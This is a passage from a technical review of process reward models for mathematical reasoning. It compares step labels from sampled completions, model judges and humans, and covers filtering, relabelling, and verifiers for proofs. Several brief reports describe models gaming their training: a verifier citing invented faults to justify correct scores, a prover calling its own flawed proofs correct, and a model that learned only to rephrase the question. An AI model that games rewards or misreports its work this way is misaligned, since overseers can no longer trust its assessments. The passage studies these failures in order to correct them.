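Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. For 860,000 solutions, they made one set of hard labels from completions and another by having a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, check each step. The solutions were the same, so the difference between these two PRMs comes from the labels. The team also trained PRMs on the Math-Shepherd dataset and on human labels from PRM800K. The table gives ProcessBench F1 for each source of problems, and the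 average accuracy over seven benchmarks when each PRM chose the best of eight solutions:

| Labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Completions (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge (Qwen) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
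| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the highest average F1 with the fewest samples. They also gave the best results on the two olympiad sets, although all of PRM800K's problems come from MATH. The comparison with human labels is less controlled, because they were made on different solutions from the other labels. In the controlled comparison, completion labels scored 13 points higher than the judge's labels on GSM8K but 20 points lower on OlympiadBench.

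The accuracies behind these F1 scores help explain the reversal. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's completion labels passed only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels passed 97.1%. This is what one would expect if many valid steps on hard problems were labeled "incorrect". The completion-trained PRM also located only 12.7% of errors, compared with 24.7% for the judge-trained one.

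Soft labels did not help; in a separate run, PRMs trained on hard and soft completion labels both averaged 40.2. The team also tried requiring more than one of the eight completions to succeed before counting a step as correct, but the PRM got worse as they raised this threshold. A higher threshold rejects more invalid steps, but it also rejects more valid steps on hard problems, and losing those valid steps evidently outweighed the benefit.

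In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between human and completion labels. Their PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 57.5 on ProcessBench, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd's completion labels averaged 25.3. The two scored about the same on GSM8K (61.2 and 60.3) but very differently on Omni-MATH (51.0 and 4.1). Multiplying the two PRMs' predicted scores raised the average to 63.0. The team then used both PRMs to label one set of solutions and trained a single model to predict both scores. The product of its two predictions averaged 65.5.

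The completion-trained PRM therefore adds something, even though it finds errors poorly on its own. On GSM8K, where the two did equally well, their product scored 74.5, so they must have made different mistakes. *DuaShepherd* calls correctness and the chance of success orthogonal, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says more cautiously that they "could be orthogonal". Strictly, that would mean that one gives no information about the other. This is too strong, because a valid step usually leaves a better chance of success than an invalid one.

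### Why best-of-N selection hides the problem

The Qwen team's three main sources of labels rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench. Completion labels come first on best-of-8 and human labels last, but only one point separates them, and all the PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The Math-Shepherd dataset came last on both tests. The results therefore show that best-of-8 accuracy is a poor measure of how well a PRM finds errors, but not that a PRM selects better when it finds fewer of them.

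One reason is that best-of-N scores only final answers. If the only candidate with the right answer contains a faulty step, a PRM that correctly rejects it gets no credit for the problem. On hard problems, up to half of the solutions with the right answer are flawed.

A PRM is not penalized for overlooking these faults, and many do overlook them. Zhang and colleagues took the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, and measured how often each PRM located the error. On the 259 from Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on PRM800K located it 28.2% of the time, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd data did so 1.2% of the time, or in about three solutions. Yet in best-of-8 selection the two PRMs differed by only 0.6 points.

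Choosing PRMs by their best-of-N results can also favour models that mostly judge the answer. When a solution's score is the minimum or the product of its step scores, the lowest-scoring step has a large influence. Four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these PRMs worked much like ORMs.

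This behaviour follows from the labels. Once a solution is finished, its chance of ending in the right answer is either 0 or 1, so a completion-trained PRM's last score predicts whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last score for such PRMs, and report that it worked better than the product or the minimum. Their detailed results support this less clearly. For three public PRMs trained on completion labels, the product averaged 64.2%, 64.2% and 64.9%, compared with 64.1%, 63.9% and 63.1% for the last score.

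### Keeping labels that two methods agree on

The Qwen team addresses this with consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the completions and the model judge place the first error at the same step, or if neither finds one. This removes the flawed fraction solution if the completer repairs step 4 but the judge spots the mistake. It also removes a sound solution if the judge accepts every step but the completer fails after one of them.

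About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. A PRM trained on them found errors much better than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

Verdicts that both methods agree on are more likely to be right than verdicts from either method alone. For example, a nine-step solution has ten possible verdicts: an error at any one of the nine steps, or no error. Suppose each method gives the right verdict 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong verdicts. They would agree on about 38% of solutions, and 95% of those verdicts would be right. In practice, both methods make more mistakes on hard problems, so their mistakes are not independent and the improvement will be smaller. Filtering by agreement probably also discards hard problems more often than easy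 ones.

For its released PRMs, the team made completion labels for 3 million solutions and kept the 1.5 million that passed the filter. The 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%, which finally beat majority voting. A 72-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 78.3 and an accuracy of 69.3%. The smaller PRM found errors better than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the much larger judge that helped select its training data, which scored 61.2 on ProcessBench.

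Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The team reasons that a step is either valid or not, so a soft label of 0.4 on a valid step only blurs the distinction. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better for OmegaPRM, but they had no judge to remove invalid steps that had passed because of a single lucky completion.

### Correcting the labels

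Filtering throws away most of the data and needs a large judge. Ding and colleagues tried to get better labels from the completions alone. Their method, SCAN, first measures how often the completer solves each problem from the beginning, a rate they call self-confidence. It discards problems where this rate is low, since most of the premature error labels come from them. On the remaining problems, it accepts solutions with right answers as fully correct and samples completions only for solutions with wrong answers. They report that generating labels this way takes 6% of the computation the usual method needs.

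SCAN then adjusts the labels near the error. Completions often locate the first mistake a step or two late, so a hard label of "correct" just before that point is doubtful. For the two steps before the first one with no successful completions, SCAN uses the soft label

y = min(c / s, 1)

where c is the success rate after the step and s is the self-confidence. Suppose a completer solves the fraction problem 80% of the time from the start, but only one in eight completions recovers from the flawed step 4. The label for that step becomes 0.125 / 0.8, or 0.16, instead of 1. Dividing by s, as EpicPRM does in a similar way, also makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable.

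The noise-aware study deals more directly with wrong steps that a completion later repairs. A 7-billion-parameter judge model reads each successful completion and decides whether a later step explicitly revises the step being labelled. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the fraction example, a completion that goes back to correct 6x − 7 would no longer support the label "correct", but one that switches to the right equation without comment could still support it.

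The reverse error, a valid step followed only by failures, leaves no such trace in the text. For these cases the researchers rely on the PRM. After a first round of training, the PRM scores all the training steps. Where its score differs from the label by more than 0.3, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. Two more rounds use thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. The method assumes that a large disagreement usually means a bad label, so the PRM's confident mistakes can become part of its training data.

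The next table compares PRMs trained from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models. The last two columns give the two accuracies on OlympiadBench:

| Training labels | Samples | Average F1 | Errors located | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain completion labels (noise-aware study) | 128,000 | 30.4 | 12.6 | 60.1 |
| The same, discounting repaired steps | 128,000 | 44.3 | 22.5 | 61.2 |
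| The same, with repeated relabelling | 128,000 | 57.4 | 35.8 | 60.5 |
| SCAN, one 1.5-billion-parameter completer | 101,000 | 56.8 | 44.9 | 45.4 |
| SCAN, three completers | 197,000 | 59.1 | 44.2 | 47.8 |
| Consensus filtering | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 55.7 | 85.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7 | 87.3 |

SCAN and noise-aware training have caught up with PRM800K's human labels on average F1. But the PRMs trained with these methods reject 39% to 55% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 13% for the PRM trained on human labels. In the noise-aware study, the share of errors located nearly tripled, while the share of correct solutions accepted stayed at about 60%. Relabelling was supposed to correct the labels of valid steps that had been marked wrong, but there is little sign that it did so on olympiad problems. SCAN's lead over PRM800K comes from GSM8K and MATH. On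 OlympiadBench, its best F1 was 45.9, compared with 50.7 for the human labels.

Ding and colleagues report an improvement of 39.2 points, from 19.9 to 59.1. The lower figure is the untrained model's score when it was prompted to act as a judge, so the comparison doesn't measure how much SCAN improves on ordinary completion labels.

These methods also improved best-of-8 selection. In the noise-aware study, average accuracy rose from 71.5% with plain completion labels to 75.9%, almost the same as majority voting at 75.8%. A PRM trained on SCAN's larger dataset averaged 70.1%, compared with 68.7% for majority voting and 69.3% for a PRM trained on PRM800K.

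### Treating the label as a count

A soft label also doesn't show how many attempts it is based on. Eight successes in 16 attempts and one in two both give 0.5, although the first is a far better estimate. A label of 0.5 has a weaker effect on training while the PRM's own score is also near 0.5, but if the PRM scores a valid step at 0.95, the label pulls that score down strongly. Ma and colleagues' argument that labels near 0.5 affect training less therefore doesn't always hold.

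*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains a PRM on the count itself. For each step, its model, BetaPRM, predicts a success rate μ and a concentration κ, which expresses how sure that prediction is. Together they define a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates, with standard deviation

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.8, a κ of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.18, and a κ of 99 gives 0.04. Training maximizes the probability of the observed count, such as 11 successes in 16 completions, under this distribution. When μ is far from the observed rate, the loss is large if κ is high and smaller if κ is low.

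The researchers tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images, using four base models. It chose among 16 solutions by average step score, with a penalty for steps whose scores were unreliable. Accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with ordinary PRMs trained on the same counts as soft labels. The reliability estimates also let a program stop sampling once one solution was safely ahead, which cut generated text by 17% to 34% and slightly raised accuracy. But detection of faulty steps barely changed. It was the same for one base model, about a point better for another, 0.7 points better for a third and 0.6 points worse for the fourth. BetaPRM refines the estimate of a step's chance of success, but even a precise estimate doesn't establish whether the step is valid.

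### When the chance of success is the right target

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that rewards should encourage steps that raise the chance of a correct final answer, whether or not those steps are valid. If the goal is a model that gets more final answers right, they say, it may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while it looks for a solution. Zhang and colleagues partly agree. They point out that always choosing the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer, and that models that predict future success suit search particularly well.

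But Setlur and colleagues don't reward the chance of success alone. Consider beam search, which keeps a few partial solutions, writes several possible next steps for each and retains the most promising results. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, and another, in a different partial solution, raises it from 30% to 50%. Ranking by the chance of success keeps the first, which did harm, and may drop the second. The team therefore adds a reward for progress, the change in the chance of success:

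A = (success rate after the step) − (success rate before it)

A separate model, the prover, supplies these rates by completing the solution. If the model being trained were its own prover, the progress reward would add nothing, because standard reinforcement learning on final answers already favours steps that raise the model's own chance of success. The full reward for a step is Q + αA, where Q is the trained model's own success rate after the step, A is the prover's progress and α is the weight given to that progress.

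The strongest available model is often a poor prover, because it succeeds after almost any step, so its success rate changes little from one step to the next. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another. If its success rate on a single attempt is c, a prover that makes K attempts and keeps any correct one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − c)ᴷ. With K = 4, its success rates after the two steps are 34% and 76%, which separates them well. With K = 32, they are 97% and almost 100%. A hard label from eight completions equals, on average, the success rate for K = 8, so hard labels from a strong completer have the same weakness. In the team's tests, K = 4 worked best. When they rewarded a model with a strong prover's success rate after each step, instead of the change in that rate, the model learned only to rephrase the question.

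A good prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train. In beam search with Gemma 2 27B, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion-parameter one. The team proves, for a simplified setting, that the guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the model's possible steps, and smaller when the prover ranks them very differently from the model.

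With the same amount of computation, beam search guided by these rewards was more than 8% more accurate on MATH than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions. In reinforcement learning, the progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over ORM rewards and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had gained only 1% to 2% over ORMs. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) still uses the approach as a standard baseline. All these gains are in the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

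More recent results suggest that validity labels help with search and reinforcement learning too. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* describes a PRM that predicts two probabilities for each step: b, that it breaks a valid solution, and ρ, that it repairs an invalid one. If pₜ is the probability that the solution is valid after step t, then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − b) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)ρ

Suppose p is 0.95 before the flawed step 4, with b = 0.9 and ρ = 0.05. It falls to 0.10. If a later step finds and corrects the slip, with b = 0.05 and ρ = 0.8, it rises again to 0.81. The model can therefore learn from both kinds of label, because step labels apply to any pₜ and a final-answer label applies to the last one. The researchers trained it with each kind alone and with both:

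| Labels used | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench F1 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Final-answer labels | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

Final-answer labels alone were much better than step labels alone for beam search, as we would expect from Setlur and colleagues' argument. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the step labels, since the researchers used only a fifth of PRM800K and mixed in three times as many examples with final-answer labels. Best-of-N again showed little of the harm from leaving out step labels. The score fell by 0.2 points, compared with 9.6 on ProcessBench, 2.7 in beam search and 3.8 in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without any PRM reached 63.0%, so in that test only a PRM trained on both kinds of label was worth using.

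### Problems without a reference answer

Every method in this section except the model judge needs a known final answer that is hard to reach by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a completer that guesses after an invalid step is right a quarter of the time. With eight completions, the invalid step gets the hard label "correct" 90% of the time.

Final-answer labels work even less well for proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion. If the task is to prove that √2 is irrational, every finished completion ends with that statement, so comparing endings would label every step "correct". SCAN cannot measure self-confidence here, BetaPRM cannot count successes, and a prover's progress is always zero. Essays, research plans and most legal or medical arguments have no single correct ending to compare with. A model could instead grade each completed proof or argument,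 but the step labels would then contain the grader's errors as well as the completer's.

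## Language models as judges of steps

A language model can judge steps without a known final answer or a translation into Lean, so it can label the proofs and open-ended arguments that sampled completions cannot. The value of its labels depends on how many of the solver's mistakes it detects.

### What a judge reads and writes

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for its judge, Qwen3-32B. The judge receives instructions to grade a student's work, two worked examples of grading, a problem and a solution, but not the right answer. For each step, it writes a short analysis that ends with "This step is correct" or "This step is incorrect". It gives no partial credit and counts an omission as an error. Its last line gives a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer. Because the phrases are fixed, a program can extract the labels by searching for them.

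On the flawed fraction solution, a good judge would multiply out 2(3x − 7) itself, get 6x − 14, and mark step 4 incorrect. One of the worked examples shows how to grade the steps after a mistake. In it, a student miscalculates a compound-interest factor, then divides by it and rounds the result properly. The sample grading marks both later steps incorrect because they use a wrong number. A judge that follows this example would also mark step 5, x = 7, incorrect.

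How a prompt asks for errors affects a model's verdicts. Pandit and colleagues tried two prompts on the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify. One asked for the number of the first wrong step. The other asked for a label on every step, and the team used those labels to find the first error. With the second prompt, GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over flawed and fully correct solutions, rose from 70.6% to 76.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5% to 66.1%. Some weaker models' F1 scores dropped, including GPT-4.1's, which fell from 21.3 to 11.9. The researchers suspect that labelling every step makes a model read more closely, which helps only if the model can check the steps.

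A written verdict also hides how unsure the judge was. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, ask for a score on a 20-point scale and then use the probabilities of all the possible scores:

R = Σ p(v) · v

If a judge gives a score of 12 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 16 a probability of 0.4, it will usually write 12, but the probability-weighted average, R, is 13.6. The team tested this on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one failed. Written scores tied in 27% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores favored the successful attempt 73.1% of the time when the program used only the most likely score, and 77.5% when it used 20 scores. These scores apply to whole attempts, but a program can read the probability of "correct" for a single step in the same way.

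### Checking each solution many times

ScalePRM tries to improve the labels by using more computation for each one. Rahman's team used Qwen2.5-14B to generate eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. They had the judge check all 64,000 solutions and compared several ways of combining its verdicts.

Outcome voting uses 16 independent checks of a solution. The majority decides whether the final answer is right, and the program keeps one randomly chosen check that agrees. Step voting takes a majority on every step and keeps a check that matches the majority throughout. The two methods can give different results when a check reaches the right overall verdict for the wrong reason. A check that marks step 3 of the flawed fraction solution wrong and step 4 correct could be kept under outcome voting, but step voting would remove it if most of the others marked step 4 wrong.

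The alternative to voting is critique. The judge checks the solution once, writes a critique of its own check that looks for missed errors and false alarms, and then merges the two into a revised version.

The team used each set of labels to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B as a PRM. One version of the PRM writes only the labels, and the other writes an analysis before each label. These are their average F1 scores on ProcessBench:

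| How the judge produced the training labels | PRM writes labels only | PRM writes analysis and labels |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then critique and revision | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome vote over 16 checks | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome vote, then critique and revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step vote over 16 checks | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Judge sees the right answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Giving the judge the right answer improved the labels-only PRM by 2.5 points, while step voting without the answer improved it by 3.6. The researchers think the answer distracts the judge, so that it accepts flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in solutions that don't. But the judge given the answer appears to have checked each solution only once, so step voting also had the advantage of about 16 times as much checking. Step voting with the answer might work better than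 either method alone.

The best PRM trained on ScalePRM's labels dropped only from 72.0 on GSM8K to 65.7 on the harder Omni-MATH, while the PRM that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K's human labels dropped from 68.2 to 44.3. ScalePRM's model is twice as large, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Its average of 67.5 is below the 73.5 that the Qwen team reached with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and consensus filtering.

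To test the judge directly, Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing its labels. A single check by the judge agreed with their labels on 76% of steps, and the step vote agreed on 89%.

They also used the PRM as the reward in reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The version that writes an analysis raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from known final answers. The labels-only version reached 44.1%, although it had done better than the analysis version on ProcessBench. In all these runs the reward was the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict, so the step labels affected the reward only indirectly.

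### Giving the judge a worked solution

Many training sets include a full worked solution to each problem, which contains much more information than the final answer. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych show the judge this solution. For each step, the judge lists the related lines in the reference solution, in the problem and elsewhere in the model's solution. It then explains how the step compares with those lines, names the type of error if there is one, and labels the step +1 or −1. In the fraction problem, it would match step 4 of the flawed copy with the reference line 5x = 6x − 14 and report a numerical error.

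A model's steps rarely correspond one to one with the lines of the reference. The model may merge three lines into one step or split one line across two steps, so the instructions and examples cover both cases. They also allow a step with no counterpart in the reference, since a valid solution can take another route.

The judge labels a whole solution in a single pass. This took fewer than half as many tokens as a tree search over completions, with competitive accuracy. The PRM was only slightly better than an ORM. When choosing among 20 solutions by Llama 3 8B, which also served as the judge, the PRM picked a correct one for 80.0% of GSM8K problems and the ORM for 79.7%. The gap was larger outside mathematics. The PRM scored 34.9% and the ORM 33.4% on questions that require combining several facts, and 43.7% and 41.7% on spatial reasoning.

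Unlike labelling from completions, this method could work for proofs if somebody has already written a reference proof. Label quality depends on that reference, and Rizvi and colleagues tested only clean references. Judges may also favour the reference's approach over other valid ones, as some of Uesato's annotators did.

### Labels from a model's own probabilities

To locate the first error in a solution, Gadetsky and colleagues score each possible position. They insert a plus sign after each step before the supposed error and a minus sign after the error itself, then take the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B assigns to those signs. The score is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities, similar to the product of PRM scores that located the error in the flawed fraction solution. The position with the highest score is the model's best guess. The method uses no reference solution,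 final answer or written verdict, so all of the signal comes from what the model learned in its earlier training, which included no step labels.

The scores become more reliable when the model sees several marked solutions in one prompt, because the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. But if every solution has its first error marked at step 3, the total score can be high simply because the model predicts that the pattern will continue, so the team added a correction. They then used reinforcement learning to train a PRM, built on the same model, to choose error positions with a high joint score. A bonus for uncertainty keeps the PRM from settling on one answer too early.

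Scoring solutions one at a time gave an average F1 of about 37 on ProcessBench, and the trained PRM reached about 48. Both are below the 52.2 that Qwen2.5-14B gets when it writes out its criticism of a solution. Rahman's team used the same model as both judge and PRM and got 61.8 with one written check per solution and 65.1 with step voting. Reading off probabilities requires much less generated text, but it seems to lose much of what the model can work out by reasoning in writing.

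The difference disappears in best-of-8 selection, where the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1% and an otherwise identical PRM trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. As with labels from completions, this is weak evidence that the two find errors equally well.

### Training a judge to read proofs

General-purpose models are often lenient with proofs, so some teams train a dedicated judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that lists the problems it finds in a proof and then scores the whole proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs on this scale. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's.

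Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 gets the full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. To fix this, experts graded the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its grade multiplies the verifier's reward, so a correct score supported by an invented fault now gets little or nothing. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The real improvement may be smaller, because the meta-verifier gave those grades and the verifier was trained to raise them.

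The two models can also label new proofs without experts:

1. The verifier analyses the proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier gives several opinions, and the majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this test, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof gets 1.
5. The team discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

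This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks. It relies on a reported fault being easier to confirm than to find. If every analysis misses a fault, the proof still gets a 1.

Shao and colleagues found that when a model had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and reports the flaws accurately receives a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect receives 0.

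The finished system wrote and checked proofs repeatedly until one passed all 64 checks or the search ran out of rounds. Human experts graded the proofs and credited the system with solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and with 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. Every proof that earned full marks had passed all 64 checks.

Yang and colleagues collected about 20,000 labelled proofs for ProofVerifier with little human checking. ProofVerifier uses a simpler reward, which gives the verifier a point if the final verdict of its long analysis matches the label. A verifier that guesses still earns the point about half the time, so training can easily reinforce bad reasoning.

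Response length made this worse. Early in training, the verifier accepted proofs in a few words but needed many to explain a rejection. Giving every response equal total weight in training strengthened the short acceptances until the analyses almost vanished. Giving every token equal weight had the opposite effect and produced long, repetitive text. The team settled on a mixture in which each token has the weight

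w = 0.6 / (G · n) + 0.4 / N

where G is the number of responses in a group, n the length of the response and N the total length of the group. With two responses of 200 and 2,000 tokens, the shorter one gets 34% of the weight, between the 50% and 9% of the two standard methods. Another language model looked for loops, garbled comments and abrupt conclusions, and responses with such defects earned nothing. It flagged at most 2% of the responses in one sampled interval, but without this filter, training often collapsed within ten updates of such text appearing.

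On the team's human-labelled test set, the 32-billion-parameter verifier judged 82.4% of proofs correctly, compared with 72.5% before training.

### How often judges are right

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges and PRMs on Hard2Verify. The first column below averages a judge's accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect steps, so guessing scores 50%. The second column gives the F1 score for finding the first error when the prompt asks for it directly.

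| Judge or PRM | Balanced accuracy on steps | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 2.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 64.2 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 37.3 |

UniversalPRM-7B was the best specialised PRM at judging individual steps, but it still did worse than most of the reasoning models. Scores on older tests were a poor guide to these results. On ProcessBench, Llama 3.3 70B has an F1 of 58.0 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has 78.3. The weak judges all failed by marking nearly every step correct.

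Newer models still tend to accept too many bad proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reports results on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had judged each proof and located its errors, so the team could test whether a model rejected a bad proof for the right reasons. The last column gives the share of undergraduate problems that each model proved correctly itself.

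| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons | Own proofs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 59.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 20.5 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best combined score when judges' reasons were scored as well as their verdicts, with an F1 of 65.1. The column on reasons is the most relevant to process supervision, because a judge that rejects a proof for an imaginary fault labels the wrong step "incorrect". The team made the test hard by keeping proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts had disagreed, so judges would do better on an ordinary sample.

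Kong's team also improved verification through training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. As in DeepSeekMath-V2, a second model checked the verifier's reasons during training. The verifier accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. On held-out proofs, it reached an F1 of 82.1 for the verdict alone, well above GPT-5.5's score. However, the training proofs were solutions to problems in the benchmark, so the verifier may be less accurate on new problems.

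### Can a PRM outgrow its judge?

A PRM trained on a judge's labels can score higher than the judge, so it may not be limited to what the judge already knows. The PRM that Rahman's team trained on single checks by Qwen2.5-14B scored almost ten points higher on ProcessBench than Qwen2.5-14B does as a prompted judge. Some of that gain may come from learning the format of the task. Voting added another 3.3 points by removing the judge's occasional mistakes. ProofVerifier, at 82.4%, also scored higher than two models that helped to label its training data, GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (74.5%). But people had audited those labels, and on an independent set of proofs it scored 81.3%, slightly behind Gemini's 82.7%.

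Voting does not help with mistakes that the judge makes most of the time. If it is right about a particular step in only 40% of its checks, a majority vote of 16 checks, with ties broken at random, is right just 21% of the time. Such steps seem to be common in ScalePRM's results. If every check had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, the vote would be right about 99% of the time, but it agreed with the researchers on only 89% of steps.

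Pandit's team found no benefit from voting when they combined up to 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B. Longer reasoning worked much better, raising the step-level F1 of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort. Voting probably didn't help because quick checks all miss the same subtle errors in olympiad proofs. On ScalePRM's easier solutions, more of a judge's mistakes are probably random, and a vote can correct those.

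In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that smaller open models were up to about 10% less accurate than the leading models at checking competition proofs, and up to about 25% less consistent. Better prompts brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of a weak judge's errors come from its prompt.

### Steps that only sound right

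Judges are particularly likely to accept a claim that is stated confidently but not fully justified. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim after proving it for a single input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, one of the stronger open judges, accepted both steps. Yang and colleagues sorted the 97 invalid proofs in their test set by type of error and found that more than half had incomplete logic. Their 8-billion-parameter model caught 42.7% of these before training and 56.8% after.

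Unfamiliar mathematics makes such gaps harder to see. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test on 21 difficult proofs, ten of them invalid. An ordinary language-model judge caught eight of the invalid proofs. The two it missed used a rigorous-looking format to present false facts from areas where the model's knowledge was weak.

One remedy is to have the judge check each inference in isolation. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A judge then checks each block separately, assuming that the results the block cites are true. In one olympiad proof, an earlier lemma had shown that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later step wrongly treated this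 as meaning that all the nonzero elements had the same sign. Placing the premise directly above the conclusion makes this error plain, though it is easy to miss in running text.

The team ran the procedure eight times with GPT-5.4 mini and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. On Hard2Verify, this caught around 90% of the wrong steps. Ordinary judging with the same model and rule caught about as many but raised more false alarms. On 100 research papers with known errors, checking by blocks found considerably more of the errors than ordinary judging. Counting every flag finds more errors but also raises more false alarms, so the right number of runs depends on whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm in training. The model may also repair a faulty step while restating it, as with translation into Lean.

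### Shared blind spots and agreement

A model that judges its own solutions may miss the same things it missed when writing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own Hard2Verify solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models'. However, GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, so some of them must have been subtle.

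Language models do not automatically become good at checking steps as they learn to solve problems, although checking may well be easier in principle, which is the usual defence of model judges. Pandit's team found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled a larger share of steps correctly in their own solutions than they had got right when writing them. A judge that accepted every step would match the solver's share, so beating it shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. Other evidence is mixed. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which won a gold medal at the 2025 olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs. In Kong's results, Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best undergraduate prover in the table but rejected the fewest invalid proofs.

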